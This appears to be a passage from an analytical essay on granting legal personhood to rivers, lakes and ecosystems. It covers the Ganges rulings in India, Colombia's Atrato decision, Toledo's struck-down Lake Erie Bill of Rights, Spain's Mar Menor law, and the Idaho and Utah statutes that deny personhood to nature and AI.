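The judges, Rajiv Sharma and Alok Singh, relied on Indian law about temples. When a worshipper gives a field to a temple's god, Indian courts have long held that the idol owns the field and that a manager called a shebait looks after it on the idol's behalf. If the priests owned it, they could sell it or leave it to their children. In 1875 the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council, then the highest court of appeal for British India, compared this manager to the manager of "an infant heir". Stone wanted to extend the same kind of guardianship to forests.

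In 1969 the Supreme Court of India held that an idol could be taxed through its shebait, the person who manages its property. In 1972 a judge in Allahabad let a deity sue as a pauper, reasoning that a limited company could do so and a god had at least as good a claim.

In a 1999 case, the Supreme Court distinguished images that people make and consecrate from "self-revealed" ones. A self-revealed image is a product of nature that worshippers discover, so it needs no ceremony. The court added that Hindus also make offerings to fire and wind, which have no fixed shape. This reasoning made it fairly easy to extend the doctrine to the Ganges, which Hindus call Mother Ganga.

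The Uttarakhand judges also quoted a 2000 ruling that made the Guru Granth Sahib, the holy book of the Sikhs, a legal person. The ruling included a short history much like Stone's, in which Roman slaves were not persons, slaves in the French colonies became persons by statute, and corporations were later created because society needed them. The judges used this history to show that lawmakers can make anything a legal person if society finds it useful. They did not claim that each new person had once seemed unthinkable, and this one probably had not in India, where gods had owned land for generations.

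The temple cases fit the Ganges less well than the judges assumed. An idol's personhood settles who owns the temple's land, and income from the land can pay for the idol's upkeep, but the Ganges received neither land nor money. A shebait also has the fairly clear job of keeping up the worship and preserving the property. A guardian of the Ganges has to decide how much water farmers may take and how much sewage is too much. The temple cases give no guidance on that, and the court gave little. Just before it gave the rivers their new status, it recommended the management board as necessary for irrigation, water supply, hydropower, navigation and industry. These are all uses of a river, so they largely fail to meet Stone's second criterion, that a court must weigh injury to the thing itself.

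The court chose these two rivers mainly because Hindus revere them. Narain (2017), in *Indian Court Recognizes Rivers as Legal Entities*, objects that this premise is troubling for minority rights and India's secularism. Gopal Krishna, writing in Media Vigil's *Misreporting on rivers juristic, legal persons and living entities* (2017), supported the ruling but thought the judges had described too narrowly who reveres the rivers. He argued that people in India worshipped rivers before the word "Hindu" existed, and that Salim's own petition showed that reverence for the Ganges crosses religious lines. Krishna may be right about the Ganges, but he doesn't answer Narain's objection. If a river's rights depend on how many people hold it sacred, a polluted stream that nobody worships has no claim. The judges also cited two constitutional articles on protecting the environment, which would cover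 any river, but made little use of them.

### Borrowed words

Several accounts connect the Ganges ruling to New Zealand's Whanganui River. The judgment cites neither the New Zealand law nor Stone, but Dialogue Earth's *Can rivers be legal entities?* points out that the judgment's wording is remarkably similar to the statute's. The Indian judges wrote that the rivers provide "physical and spiritual sustenance" and support communities "from mountains to sea", and they appointed officials as the rivers' "human face", all of which closely follows the Whanganui Act. New Zealand's Parliament had passed the bill five days before the Uttarakhand ruling, and it became law on the day of the ruling, so the judges could have worked from the bill or from news reports about it.

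They borrowed far fewer of the practical arrangements. The Uttarakhand judgment is 12 pages long, provides no fund, and covers the rivers' guardians in a few sentences.

### Guardians who worked for the state

The judges relied on a court's traditional power to protect those who cannot protect themselves. They gave the Ganges, the Yamuna and all their tributaries "all corresponding rights, duties and liabilities of a living person". They named three guardians: the director of Namami Gange, the national programme to clean the Ganges; the chief secretary of Uttarakhand, the state's most senior civil servant; and its advocate general, the state government's lawyer, who was to represent the rivers in all legal proceedings.

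Naming the advocate general as a guardian of the Ganges was an odd choice for judges who had just accused the state of failing to govern. Anybody suing for the health of the river would probably sue the government of Uttarakhand, among others, and the advocate general would then have to act against his own client. Stone's plan to have attorneys general supervise the guardians had a milder form of this problem, but in Uttarakhand no independent group represented the river.

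Ten days later, on 30 March 2017, the same court extended legal personhood to glaciers, lakes, air, meadows, forests, wetlands, springs and waterfalls. Vikalp Sangam's *Rivers and Human Rights* reproduces this part of the ruling. The lawyer Lalit Miglani had asked the court to treat the Himalayas, glaciers and streams "at par with pious rivers Ganga and Yamuna", according to Dialogue Earth's *Indian regional court gives rights to nature*. The judges also appointed more guardians, including M.C. Mehta, a well-known environmental lawyer with no post in the state government.

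In Uttarakhand, one extension of rights made the next one easier almost at once, but it is less clear what the second extension meant. It included the air over the state, which has no fixed boundaries as a river does, and nobody explained what duties or liabilities air could have. Jolly and Menon (2021), in *Of Ebbs and Flows*, welcome the change of outlook in the two rulings but criticise the court for giving "vaguely contoured rights" to natural things without enough thought about the legal consequences.

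### The state's appeal

The government of Uttarakhand appealed to the Supreme Court. Down To Earth reported that one of its grounds was that victims of floods on the Ganges and Yamuna could sue the rivers' guardians. The fear was reasonable, because floods and landslides had killed thousands of people in the state in June 2013, and the High Court had expressly given the rivers liabilities. Stone had expected a river's trust fund to pay for flood damage, but the Ganges had no fund, so a claimant would naturally turn to the three officials who were its guardians. The High Court also did not give those officials the protection from personal liability that the Whanganui's representatives have.

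The state's other main argument was that the central government should make the policy on protecting the rivers because they run through different states, according to the legal publisher SCC Online. The Ganges flows from Uttarakhand through several other Indian states and then into Bangladesh. This objection is hard to answer, because the chief secretary of Uttarakhand has no authority over most of the river's course and cannot, for example, close a tannery in Uttar Pradesh.

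The state also argued that the rivers' status was unsustainable in law, according to OsloMet's *The Ganges and Yamuna Rivers*, a university page. But one of its ministers said that the government was "not against according of living entity status to the two holy rivers", as The Independent's *Ganga, Jamuna not living entities* (2017) reported from the Times of India. Stone had prepared his readers for opponents who would laugh at rights for nature, whereas Uttarakhand's government accepted the idea in public and reportedly appealed over the law and the practical consequences. The defensive reading of Stone's argument answers ridicule, so it does not help against these objections.

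### What the Supreme Court decided

The Supreme Court of India heard the petition on 7 July 2017. Its order in *The State of Uttarakhand & Ors. Versus Mohd. Salim & Ors* (2017) told the other side to respond and suspended the ruling under appeal: "In the meantime, the operation of the impugned order shall remain stayed." The two judges gave no reasons and did not discuss whether a river can be a legal person.

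A senior lawyer appeared for the state, which had brought the appeal. The record lists one person on the other side, representing himself, and marks him "Not present". No lawyer appeared for the rivers. The state's own advocate general was responsible for representing them in all legal proceedings.

Many accounts get the result wrong. OsloMet says the Supreme Court "overturned" the decision and dates this to March 2017, and the newsletter The Earthly says the court reversed it. As early as 2017, Krishna complained that the press had given the impression that the Supreme Court had found the rivers not to be living entities. The difference matters in Indian law because, as the Supreme Court explained in *Shree Chamundi Mopeds*, a 1992 company case, quashing an order wipes it out, whereas a stay only stops it from operating.

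A separate challenge to the Ganges ruling, *Smt. Mahmuda Vs Mohd. Salim and others* (2017), was on the Supreme Court of India's list in November 2017. By December 2019 the court had grouped the appeals against both Uttarakhand rulings. Jolly and Menon say this effectively stayed the second ruling as well as the first. As of 2026, the court does not appear to have issued a final judgment upholding or rejecting the personhood of the Ganges, which seems to have remained suspended since July 2017.

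### Indian rulings after the stay

The stay on the Ganges ruling has lasted more than nine years, longer than expected if an extension of rights becomes ordinary once somebody has made it. Elsewhere in India, however, judges have continued to grant legal personhood to natural things. Down To Earth's *Tamil Nadu’s Tamirabharani or Porunai river is now a ‘legal person’* lists a 2018 ruling that covered the entire animal kingdom, a similar 2019 ruling from Haryana, and a 2020 ruling on Sukhna, a lake in Chandigarh, that appointed the citizens as its guardians.

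These rulings are weaker evidence of a trend than they look, because Justice Sharma, who wrote the Ganges judgment, sat in all three cases. A 2022 ruling by the Madras High Court, at the other end of the country, is better evidence. It declared "Mother Nature" a living being with rights, duties and liabilities, although, according to The Swaddle's *Madras HC Grants Nature ‘Living Being’ Status, Noting Its Legal Rights*, a former official had brought the case to contest disciplinary proceedings for giving somebody title to forest land.

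On 23 July 2026 the same court recognised the Tamirabarani, a river in Tamil Nadu, as a deity and therefore a legal person. People had been polluting the river with funeral rites and waste. According to LiveLaw's *Madras High Court Recognizes Tamirabarani River As Juristic Person* (2026), Justices G.R. Swaminathan and B. Pugalendhi held that nobody may pollute it in the name of religion, though mourners may still immerse ashes there. Subramaniam and Singhal, in *A river became a deity and a person between two hearings*, interpret the ruling as an attempt to use faith to change how people see the river and get them to obey environmental law.

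The attempt may work, but it is hard to reconcile with the explanatory reading of Stone's argument. Some of the people polluting the Tamirabarani were there because they considered it holy. They already believed, without a court ruling, that the river had worth beyond its uses, but their reverence had not kept it clean.

Down To Earth's article on the Tamirabarani calls the ruling a revival after earlier setbacks, but criticises Indian courts for giving rivers duties as well as rights, since a river with duties can be sued. It wrongly describes the Whanganui as having only rights, when the New Zealand Act gives it liabilities too. The criticism of the Indian courts is still fair, as Uttarakhand's appeal had shown.

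### The Atrato and its miners

The Uttarakhand ruling has had some influence even while suspended. *Relación entre derecho y naturaleza* (2025), a Colombian article on the Atrato, begins with a quotation that rivers are alive, breathe and sustain communities from the mountains to the sea. The quotation, credited to a 2019 work, is nearly identical to what the Indian judges wrote about the Ganges.

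The Atrato runs through Chocó, a rainforest region on Colombia's Pacific side where most people are Afro-Colombian or Indigenous. Illegal miners dredge its bed and banks for gold. They use mercury to separate the gold from the sediment, and some of the mercury escapes into the water and builds up in the fish that people eat. *Análisis de la sentencia T-622 de 2016* (Cuesta Palacios and Pedraza Nájar, 2021), a study of the case, begins with the harm this mining has done to health and the environment.

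A regional forum and several community councils sued with the help of Tierra Digna, a legal organisation. They sought protection of their own fundamental rights through the *tutela*, a fast procedure for such claims, and named 26 state bodies as defendants, according to *El río Atrato hoy ¡tiene derechos!*. Two lower courts rejected the case, saying it belonged in a different procedure. The Constitutional Court took it up and decided for the communities on 10 November 2016, in a ruling known as T-622. It found that the state had violated their rights, including those to life, health, water and food, by failing to stop the mining. It also gave rights to the river, which went beyond the communities' claims.

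The court connected the two through biocultural rights, which are the rights of an ethnic community to look after its territory and natural resources according to its own laws and customs. These rights are based on the idea that a people's way of life and the place where it lives depend on each other. If mercury makes the fish unsafe, a fishing village loses its food and, in time, the knowledge and customs that went with fishing. A court that wants to protect the culture therefore has to protect the river. Like Stone, the judges also valued nature for itself, drawing on what Takacs calls ecocentric philosophy. But as with the Whanganui, much of the case for the river rested on the people who belonged to it.

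The court recognised the Atrato, its basin and its tributaries as having rights to protection, conservation, maintenance and restoration, as UN Women's *Defendiendo el río Atrato* (2019) sets out. T-622 lists tasks for the government and does not analyse the concept of legal personality, which took up most of the Uttarakhand judgment. The government had a year or less to produce plans to clean up the river, end illegal mining and restore the communities' food supply, and to have experts study the mercury in the water and in people. Three public watchdogs, including the national ombudsman, were to monitor progress.

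The state and the communities became the river's joint guardians, supported by a commission. Making the state a guardian has the same flaw as in Uttarakhand, because the court had just found the state at fault. But the communities can speak for the river themselves, so if officials lose interest or change sides, someone with legal authority and a reason to care can still object, whereas the Ganges had no such guardian in July 2017.

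T-622 also had an advantage that had little to do with its merits. It came from Colombia's highest court on constitutional questions, so the losing ministries could not ask a higher court to suspend it. In India, the Supreme Court could suspend the Uttarakhand High Court's ruling. Either ruling might have fared differently if it had come from a court at the other level, so it would be rash to conclude that Colombians were more willing than Indians to accept a river's rights.

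### What has become of the orders

The authorities have carried out the Colombian court's orders only in part. In its statement *Actividades para el cumplimiento de la sentencia T-622*, the Ministerio de Ambiente y Desarrollo Sostenible, the environment ministry, said that the government had called on other ministries and sectors to contribute to the river's recovery, each within its own powers. This coordination is a reasonable first step, but it does not show that the water is cleaner. In a study accepted for publication in January 2026, Rojas Lemus and Hinestroza Cuesta (2026) were still assessing how far Chocó's regional environmental authority had complied with orders whose deadlines had passed years before. Even a perfect result in such an assessment would not show that the Atrato had recovered, since an agency can write every plan a court asks for while dredging continues.

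Ecuador's Los Cedros ruling helps explain why the Atrato is a harder case. The companies at Los Cedros left after the court cancelled their permits, but the Atrato's miners had been working illegally, without permits, since before the river had rights. The 26 defendants were the public bodies that had failed to stop them. To carry out T-622, the state has to control a remote region where armed groups profit from gold, which it had not managed to do under its existing mining and environmental laws.

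Colombian courts now recognise the rights of rivers almost routinely. Takacs lists later decisions in favour of the Amazon, a high-altitude ecosystem and several other rivers, including one by a municipal civil court in 2019. Ramírez Cleves (2025), in *Los derechos de la naturaleza en Colombia*, treats T-622 as the starting point for a series of such judgments. A local judge who recognises a river's rights today is following precedent, and colleagues are unlikely to find the ruling strange. These rulings are the best support in either country for the claim that an extension of rights becomes ordinary once it is made.

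People routinely respect corporate rights, Stone's favourite comparison, without a court having to supervise them. When a company buys a factory, for example, it becomes the owner that day, and others treat it as the owner. The Atrato's right to restoration, by contrast, still depends on whether ministries find the money and whether anyone can remove the dredges.

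## Lake Erie and Spain's Mar Menor lagoon

Farm run-off has badly damaged both Lake Erie, on the border between the United States and Canada, and the Mar Menor, a shallow lagoon on Spain's Mediterranean coast. Local people campaigned successfully for laws giving each of them legal rights. A federal judge struck down the Lake Erie law in 2020, while Spain's Constitutional Court upheld the Mar Menor law in 2024. The Lake Erie campaign followed a model that a small town in Pennsylvania had tried against sewage sludge.

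### Tamaqua's ordinance of 2006

Sewage sludge is the waste left after a treatment plant cleans water. Companies spread it on farmland as fertiliser and on old mining land. Tamaqua, a Pennsylvania borough of about 7,000 people (CELDF, *Tamaqua Borough, Pennsylvania*, 2015), wanted to keep it out. Its Sewage Sludge Ordinance (Tamaqua Borough, 2006) named two boys who had died of staph infections soon after contact with sludge, and quoted a federal inspector's finding that the Environmental Protection Agency could not assure the public that the practice was safe. But the council had no power to stop anyone who followed the state and federal rules.

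The councillors instead banned corporations from spreading sludge, while individuals could still do so after paying for tests on every truckload. They made it unlawful for a corporation to interfere with the "existence and flourishing" of ecosystems, and declared ecosystems "persons" for the purpose of enforcing their civil rights. Any resident could sue over damage to an ecosystem, even without a personal connection to the place, and the damages would go to the borough to restore it. As written, the ordinance meets all three of Stone's criteria. Eco Jurisprudence Monitor calls Tamaqua the first American community to recognise nature's rights in a local ordinance.

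The ordinance also declared that, within Tamaqua, corporations that spread sludge were not persons under the US Constitution. Stone had cited corporate personhood as a precedent for giving nature rights, but Tamaqua's council wanted to take it away from these companies because they could use their constitutional rights against the borough. No borough can decide who is a person under the Constitution, and the councillors seem to have expected trouble, since the ordinance required them to hold public meetings about expanding local control if a higher government tried to overturn it. They were using the rights of ecosystems at least partly to contest who governed the town.

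### Toledo votes for the lake

In August 2014, officials in Toledo, Ohio, warned residents not to drink the tap water because a toxin from Lake Erie had got into the supply. The water stayed undrinkable for nearly three days. Algal blooms in the lake can release such toxins, and the blooms come largely from manure and fertiliser that wash off farms. JURIST's *Federal judge rules Lake Erie Bill of Rights unconstitutional* (2020) describes this source of pollution as unregulated in Ohio.

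Residents responded with a campaign for a Lake Erie Bill of Rights, helped by the Community Environmental Legal Defense Fund, the group that had worked with Tamaqua. They collected more than 10,000 signatures, enough to force a special election on 26 February 2019. About 60 per cent of the 16,215 voters supported the measure, or roughly 10,000 people, about as many as had signed the petition. The Ohio Chamber of Commerce's *This is Not a Close Call*, written from the opponents' side, put turnout at 9 per cent.

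The measure gave the lake and its watershed a right to "exist, flourish, and naturally evolve". It also gave residents rights to a clean and healthy environment and to local self-government. The city or any resident could sue to enforce these rights. A business or government that infringed them, wherever it was based, committed an offence and owed the maximum fine that state law allowed. State laws and permits that conflicted with the measure had no force in Toledo.

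Drewes Farms, a partnership based 40 miles from the city, sued the morning after the vote, as the Toledo Blade (2020) reported. The State of Ohio joined the case on the farm's side a few months later. Judge Jack Zouhary suspended the measure until he decided the case, with the agreement of the farm and the city.

In the US District Court for the Northern District of Ohio's *Order Invalidating Lake Erie Bill of Rights* (2020), Zouhary first considered whether the farm had standing, citing the Mineral King case, and found that it did. The farm spread fertiliser in the lake's watershed, and any Toledo resident could have sued it for that, so it could challenge the measure without waiting to be sued. Lake Erie was not a party to the case. The city defended the measure, and a campaign group, Toledoans for Safe Water, filed a supporting brief.

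### Why the judge found it too vague

The Fourteenth Amendment guarantees due process, and courts have long held that this requires clear laws. A law is void if people of ordinary intelligence have to guess what it means. Zouhary gave the usual reasons, that a vague law can trap people who had no warning they were breaking it and lets prosecutors, judges and juries enforce it arbitrarily. He added that requiring clarity makes lawmakers choose between competing values themselves.

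Zouhary then compared the measure with other local laws that courts had struck down. Cincinnati had made it a crime to gather on a pavement in a manner "annoying" to passers-by. A township near Detroit had limited the ice-free water around docks to a "reasonable radius" without defining "reasonable". Columbus had banned certain guns and similar models with "slight modifications". He thought the rights in Toledo's measure were even less clear.

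Catching fish, removing invasive species, driving a petrol car, pulling up weeds or planting corn might infringe the lake's right to flourish, and the measure gave no way to tell. Drewes Farms could therefore reasonably fear that even a small amount of fertiliser was illegal. The residents' right to a clean and healthy environment failed for the same reason, because people disagree about what counts as clean. The right to self-government was also defective, because the penalty for violating it was the maximum fine under state law for that violation, and Ohio law set no such fine. Without these three rights, the rest of the measure was meaningless, so Zouhary struck down all of it.

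The judge said the measure's language sounded powerful but had no practical meaning. That goes too far, since a bloom that poisons a city's water plainly stops a lake from flourishing. But many farms feed the same bloom, and none of them could work out from the word "flourish" how much fertiliser is too much. A farm could have complied with the kind of procedural duty Stone favoured. Toledo's measure included no such duty, and it imposed a fine for violating a standard that nobody could apply in advance.

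Zouhary suggested Madison, Wisconsin, as a better model. In 2004 the city restricted fertilisers containing phosphorus, which feeds algae, and it won when the industry sued. A landowner can easily tell whether a bag of fertiliser contains phosphorus. But Madison's rule applied within the city limits. A similar rule in Toledo would have been lawful, but it would not have covered Drewes Farms, the farm that sued, which is 40 miles away.

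The judge's second ground was that the measure exceeded Toledo's powers. Ohio's constitution lets cities manage their internal affairs, but Lake Erie borders four states and two countries, so city laws to protect it are generally void when they conflict with state law. Zouhary cited a 2015 ruling from Pennsylvania that struck down part of a similar ordinance in Grant Township for the same reason. Even a clearly written bill of rights would have failed wherever it contradicted Ohio's laws. Ohio's attorney general, Dave Yost, called for saving the lake by legal means in his office's *Federal Judge Invalidates Lake Erie Bill of Rights* (2020).

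### Ohio and Florida close the route

In July 2019, before the ruling, Ohio's legislature added a clause to the state budget denying nature and ecosystems standing in the courts of common pleas, the state's main trial courts, and barring anyone from suing there on their behalf. Cities could still declare that a lake had rights, but residents could not enforce those rights in the courts they would most naturally have used.

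In 2020 Florida's legislature used pre-emption in the stricter sense, by removing local governments' power to grant legal rights to plants, animals, bodies of water or any other part of the natural environment. That November, about 89 per cent of voters in Orange County, which includes Orlando, nonetheless approved rights for the county's waters. Campaigners then sued a developer in the name of Lake Mary Jane and several other waters. A state judge dismissed the case in 2022 because the state law overrode the county's vote.

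Stone expected proposals like these to fail at first because people could not imagine them. But most of Orange County's voters evidently could, as could the legislators who banned the idea. The obstacle in Florida was that the state government disagreed with the voters and had the power to overrule them. Idaho and Utah have since gone further and denied legal personhood to nature.

### The campaign for the Mar Menor

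The Mar Menor covers 135 square kilometres and is four metres deep on average. A strip of land 22 kilometres long separates it from the Mediterranean. Fertiliser from the farms inland feeds algae, which use up the oxygen in the water when they decay. Thousands of dead and dying fish washed ashore in October 2019, and at the end of that month more than 55,000 people marched in Cartagena to demand that the authorities save the lagoon. Another mass die-off followed in August 2021.

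Spanish citizens can put a bill before parliament by collecting 500,000 signatures. A campaign led by Teresa Vicente, a law professor in Murcia, collected more than 600,000 for a bill to make the Mar Menor lagoon a legal person. Parliament passed it in September 2022, and the lagoon became the first ecosystem in Europe with rights of its own, as Grodira and Siyez (2026) note in *El Mar Menor y sus derechos*.

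BOE's *Ley 19/2022, de 30 de septiembre* (2022) closely resembles earlier rights-of-nature texts from other countries. It gives the lagoon and its basin rights to protection, conservation, maintenance and restoration, the same four that Colombia's Constitutional Court gave the Atrato. The duty to restrict activities that could cause extinctions or permanently alter natural cycles closely follows Ecuador's constitution. The lagoon's right to exist and "evolve naturally" covers the water's natural features, communities of organisms, soil, and land and water subsystems. Toledo's measure, which a judge in Ohio threw out in 2020, had almost exactly the same list. This doesn't prove that the Spanish drafters copied it, but the match is hard to explain otherwise.

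Spain's legislators were more careful about who would act for the lagoon. The law sets up three bodies:

- The Committee of Representatives has 13 members, with three from the national government, three from the regional government and seven citizens. It proposes measures and checks that people respect the lagoon's rights.
- The Monitoring Commission has members from eight municipalities and from groups such as farmers, fishermen, trade unions and environmentalists.
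- The Scientific Committee consists of unpaid experts who advise the other two.

Anyone may also sue in the lagoon's name, and those who win recover their full costs, including lawyers' fees. Spanish law combines official representatives with Ecuador's open access to the courts. It also addresses legal costs, which article 71 of Ecuador's constitution omits.

### Vox's challenge

Fifty-two members of parliament from the far-right party Vox asked the Constitutional Court to strike the law down. They argued that the national parliament had no authority to make a special law for one place in one region, and that only human beings and the groups they form can have rights. They also complained that the lagoon's rights were vague and that the law provided for penalties without defining any offence.

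The Tribunal Constitucional rejected the whole challenge in its *Sentencia 142/2024, de 20 de noviembre de 2024* (2024). On the first point, the majority answered that parliament can legislate for national parks, which are also particular places. On the second, it held that giving the lagoon legal personality does not make it the equal of a human being. The majority thought the law strengthened human dignity, because people can live with dignity only in a healthy environment. It described the law as a move from a human-centred view of nature to a "moderate ecocentrism", which values ecosystems for their own sake but still allows people to use them.

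The majority also listed laws from Ecuador, Bolivia, New Zealand and elsewhere to show that the technique had precedents. The list was somewhat too broad, since the Australian statute on it recognises the Yarra as a living entity but does not make it a legal person. Still, judges who might have found the idea bizarre in 1972 could now treat it as part of an international movement. This is better evidence than most of Stone's that one extension of rights makes the next easier.

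Vox's complaint about vagueness resembled the one that had succeeded in Ohio, but the Spanish court declined to examine most of it. The court called the challenge to the lagoon's rights hypothetical, because whether a farmer or a company had infringed them would depend on other laws and on the facts of a case. Zouhary had considered what Toledo's measure might forbid before anyone used it, whereas the Spanish judges preferred to wait until someone used the lagoon's law.

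The court held that the law created no offences. Article 4 makes anyone who violates the lagoon's rights liable under the existing criminal, civil and environmental rules, and article 5 invalidates official acts that break the law. The government's own lawyer had called article 4 "merely programmatic" and article 5 a "rhetorical reminder". Zouhary had struck down Toledo's right to self-government partly because it was "an aspirational statement, not a rule of law". In Spain a similar description helped to save the law, but a person who sues for the lagoon may also need to show that the defendant broke some other rule.

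Five of the twelve judges dissented. They called the lagoon's rights "ethereal" and asked whether farmers who had worked lawfully before 2022 were now liable for harming it, a question the majority had not answered. They objected that the law makes governments and local residents pay for restoration, when European law says the polluter should. Writing a few weeks after floods had killed more than 200 people in eastern Spain, they also worried that giving a stream rights could stop people from altering its channel to prevent a disaster. They said parliament could have made the Mar Menor a national park instead, as happened with Mineral King. This is the dissent's best argument, because officials already know how to enforce a national park's rules.

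The legal scholar Lozano Cutanda (2025) argues in *La personificación jurídica del Mar Menor* that legal uncertainty persists even after the judgment. Plaza Martín (2025), in *La Hidra de Lerna en el Mar Menor*, compares the lagoon's crisis to the Hydra of Greek myth because the crisis returns after every attempt to end it.

### Why Spain's law survived and Toledo's did not

The level of government probably mattered most. Toledo's voters tried to override state law, and the state went to court against them. In Spain, the national parliament passed the law and the national government defended it. Geography also helped the Spanish law, because a single legislature has authority over the lagoon's whole basin, whereas no government controls all of Lake Erie.

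The central right is nearly the same in both texts, so its wording explains less of the difference in outcome than Zouhary's criticism suggests. The important differences are in the other provisions. Spanish legislators added a paragraph of explanation to each right, relied on existing penalties and named people to represent the lagoon. Toledo's campaigners created an offence and declared state permits invalid, which gave both the farm and the state a reason to sue immediately.

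The opponents differed too. In Ohio, they were a farm that stood to lose from the law and a state defending its authority. In Spain, a single party brought the challenge, and the dissenting judges complained that other parties had accepted the law without thinking it through. Zouhary wrote that the Lake Erie case was not close, but the Mar Menor's personhood would have failed on much the same grounds if two of the seven judges in the majority had voted the other way.

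Neither campaign depended on an Indigenous people's claim, unlike those for the Whanganui and, in large part, the Atrato. The Spanish dissenters objected that rights for nature were understandable in countries with Indigenous beliefs about a living earth, but foreign to Spain's traditions. The law's preamble cites instead the "strong emotional attachment" that people in Murcia feel to the lagoon, and uses the Colombian court's idea of biocultural rights. The majority didn't require any such tradition. Spain therefore shows that a legislature can make an ecosystem a legal person without an Indigenous claim. Toledo's failure is not evidence against this, because Zouhary's objections would also have applied to an Indigenous campaign for the same text.

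### The guardians at work

The law gave the Monitoring Commission three months to form, but the government did not issue the rules for the guardianship bodies until February 2025, in BOE's *Reial decret 90/2025, d'11 de febrer* (2025). The commission first met that May. By January 2026 it had held four meetings and had asked, in the lagoon's name, for faster work on a land-use plan and flood defences. La Opinión de Murcia's *Abren un segundo plazo de inscripción para los interesados en participar* (2026) reports that a search for seven new citizen members of the Committee of Representatives attracted only eight candidates, six of whom qualified.

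Vicente, who had led the campaign, chaired the Committee of Representatives until she resigned on 17 December 2025. She said the public authorities on the committee had systematically blocked its work. Citizens hold seven of the 13 seats, but some decisions require a larger majority and the authorities' support. Her successor was Daniel Caballero, the head of the national government's coastal authority in Murcia, according to La Opinión de Murcia's *El jefe de Demarcación de Costas asume la presidencia del Comité* (2026). His appointment followed the chair's normal rotation, but it put an official from one of the bodies she had accused in charge. Vicente still defended the law and thought the problem could be fixed.

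The committee has been more active since then, though it has mostly made requests. In June 2026 it asked for studies of heavy metals in farm soil and of the harm done by jet skis, and wanted officials to stop licensing new jet-ski businesses (La Opinión de Murcia, *La Tutoría del Mar Menor eleva la presión*, 2026). In July it asked the harbour authority whether boats were obeying the existing rules, and urged the regional government to speed up the land-use plan that the commission had already requested (La Opinión de Murcia, *Acuífero, metales pesados y motos de agua marcan la agenda del Comité*, 2026). In October it was still demanding information about water management (El Latido, *La Tutoría del Mar Menor exige información a las administraciones*, 2026).

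Farmers have sued over a different law, Law 3/2020, which Murcia's regional assembly passed in 2020. It limits farming near the lagoon and does not depend on the lagoon being a person. More than 300 farmers argued that the limits made their farms uneconomic and violated their property rights. In July 2026 the region's highest court ruled against them, holding that the lagoon's recovery outweighed their private interests, according to La Opinión de Murcia's *El TSJ cierra la puerta al intento de más de 300 agricultores* (2026). The farmers' decision to challenge this law suggests that ordinary rules affect them more than the lagoon's personhood does. Those rules resemble the fertiliser limits that Zouhary recommended to Toledo, except that a regional government can apply them to the farms themselves.

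The conservative People's Party and Vox now want the regional assembly to amend the 2020 law. All three guardianship bodies oppose the changes. When the Committee of Representatives voted in June to oppose the changes, the national government's members supported the motion and the regional government's members abstained. About fifty organisations have also asked the assembly to reject the bill, according to El Latido's *Medio centenar de organizaciones sociales se oponen a la reforma* (2026).

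## Idaho and Utah laws that deny personhood to nature and AI

Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed nonpersonhood statutes, which forbid recognising listed things as legal persons. Both lists include AI as well as rivers and animals. Ohio and Florida stopped towns and residents from acting on nature's rights, but did not declare that nature could never be a legal person. Liebman, who chairs an animal-justice programme at the University of San Francisco's law school, wrote the fullest history of the Idaho and Utah laws, drawing on the hearings and floor debates. He opposes both laws but quotes their supporters at length.

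### Idaho's emergency

Tammy Nichols, a Republican in Idaho's House of Representatives, introduced the bill in February 2022. The first version denied personhood to "animals" and "inanimate objects". Human beings are animals, and a corporation is arguably an inanimate object, so the bill could have been read as denying personhood to people and companies. Six days after the first hearing, she brought the committee a corrected version. The final law bars personhood for "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects". It expressly does not revoke the status of any municipality, corporation or other business entity that Idaho recognised before 1 July 2022.

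Nichols's original bill declared an emergency, which lets a law take effect sooner. When a committee member asked whether anyone in Idaho was seeking personhood for nonhumans, she said nobody was and called the bill "proactive". She told senators that the agriculture industry had raised the issue with her because rights for farm animals could interfere with its business. She also warned that groups were using personhood to keep people from using natural resources. A farming state had some reason to worry, since Toledo's voters had recently exposed a farm 40 miles away to fines for infringing a lake's right to flourish.

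Nichols's examples were much weaker. She said a tree had become a person and now owned a house. The tree was an oak in Athens, Georgia, whose owner supposedly deeded it to itself in 1832, along with the land within eight feet. The deed may never have existed, no court has ruled on it, and the original oak blew down in 1942. She also said an orangutan had kept its personhood under an "agreement" when it moved to Florida. An Argentine court had called the orangutan, Sandra, a nonhuman person, but an appeals court vacated that part of the ruling, and Liebman found no such agreement. Her last example was a robot brothel in Texas that she said was about to give its robots workers' rights. A Canadian company had planned a robot brothel in Houston in 2018, but the city banned it, and nobody had proposed rights for the robots.

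In the Senate, Michelle Stennett asked why corporations could be persons if other nonhuman things could not. Nichols replied only that the bill would not affect corporations. Another senator, Grant Burgoyne, called personhood for animals "just absurd and ridiculous and wrong". James Patrick said he loved his tractor but it didn't count. The bill passed the House by 50 votes to 17 and the Senate by 30 to 5.

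### Utah's list

Utah's law began when a constituent suggested it to Walt Brooks, a Republican representative. "I honestly just laughed," he told a committee in January 2024, because it seemed silly to need a law saying what a person was. Then he searched online and concluded that lawyers and environmentalists were using personhood as a weapon. He mentioned a river in Brazil, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo, and people who objected to making dairy cows pregnant without their consent.

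Utah also had its own campaign, in which a group called Save Our Great Salt Lake sought legal rights for the lake, which is drying up. Six residents spoke against the bill denying personhood at its first hearing. One of them, a master's student, cited a survey in which 60 per cent of Utahns at least somewhat supported a rights-of-nature approach to protecting the lake. The House passed the bill by 58 votes to 11, and the Senate passed it by 19 to 6 without floor debate.

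The law forbids courts, agencies, local governments and the legislature to grant or recognise legal personhood in eleven categories. These include AI, inanimate objects, bodies of water, land, plants, nonhuman animals, weather, "atmospheric gases" and "an astronomical object". Corporations are not on the list. The law defines legal personhood as the rights and obligations of an individual or of "a person other than an individual", so its definition covers persons that are not human. Brooks nonetheless summed up the bill by saying that a person was a human being "and that's it". Senator Michael Kennedy wrongly told a hearing that corporations had rights but not personhood. Corporations are legal persons in every state, including Utah.

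Kennedy also asked how anyone would give a cow a driving licence or a vote. Nobody had proposed that, and newborn babies are legal persons even though they can't drive or vote. Representative Norm Thurston had a better objection. He thought Utah could protect animals with ordinary welfare laws, whereas personhood would raise difficult questions about guardianship. The guardians of the Ganges and the Mar Menor have had trouble, which gives his objection some support.

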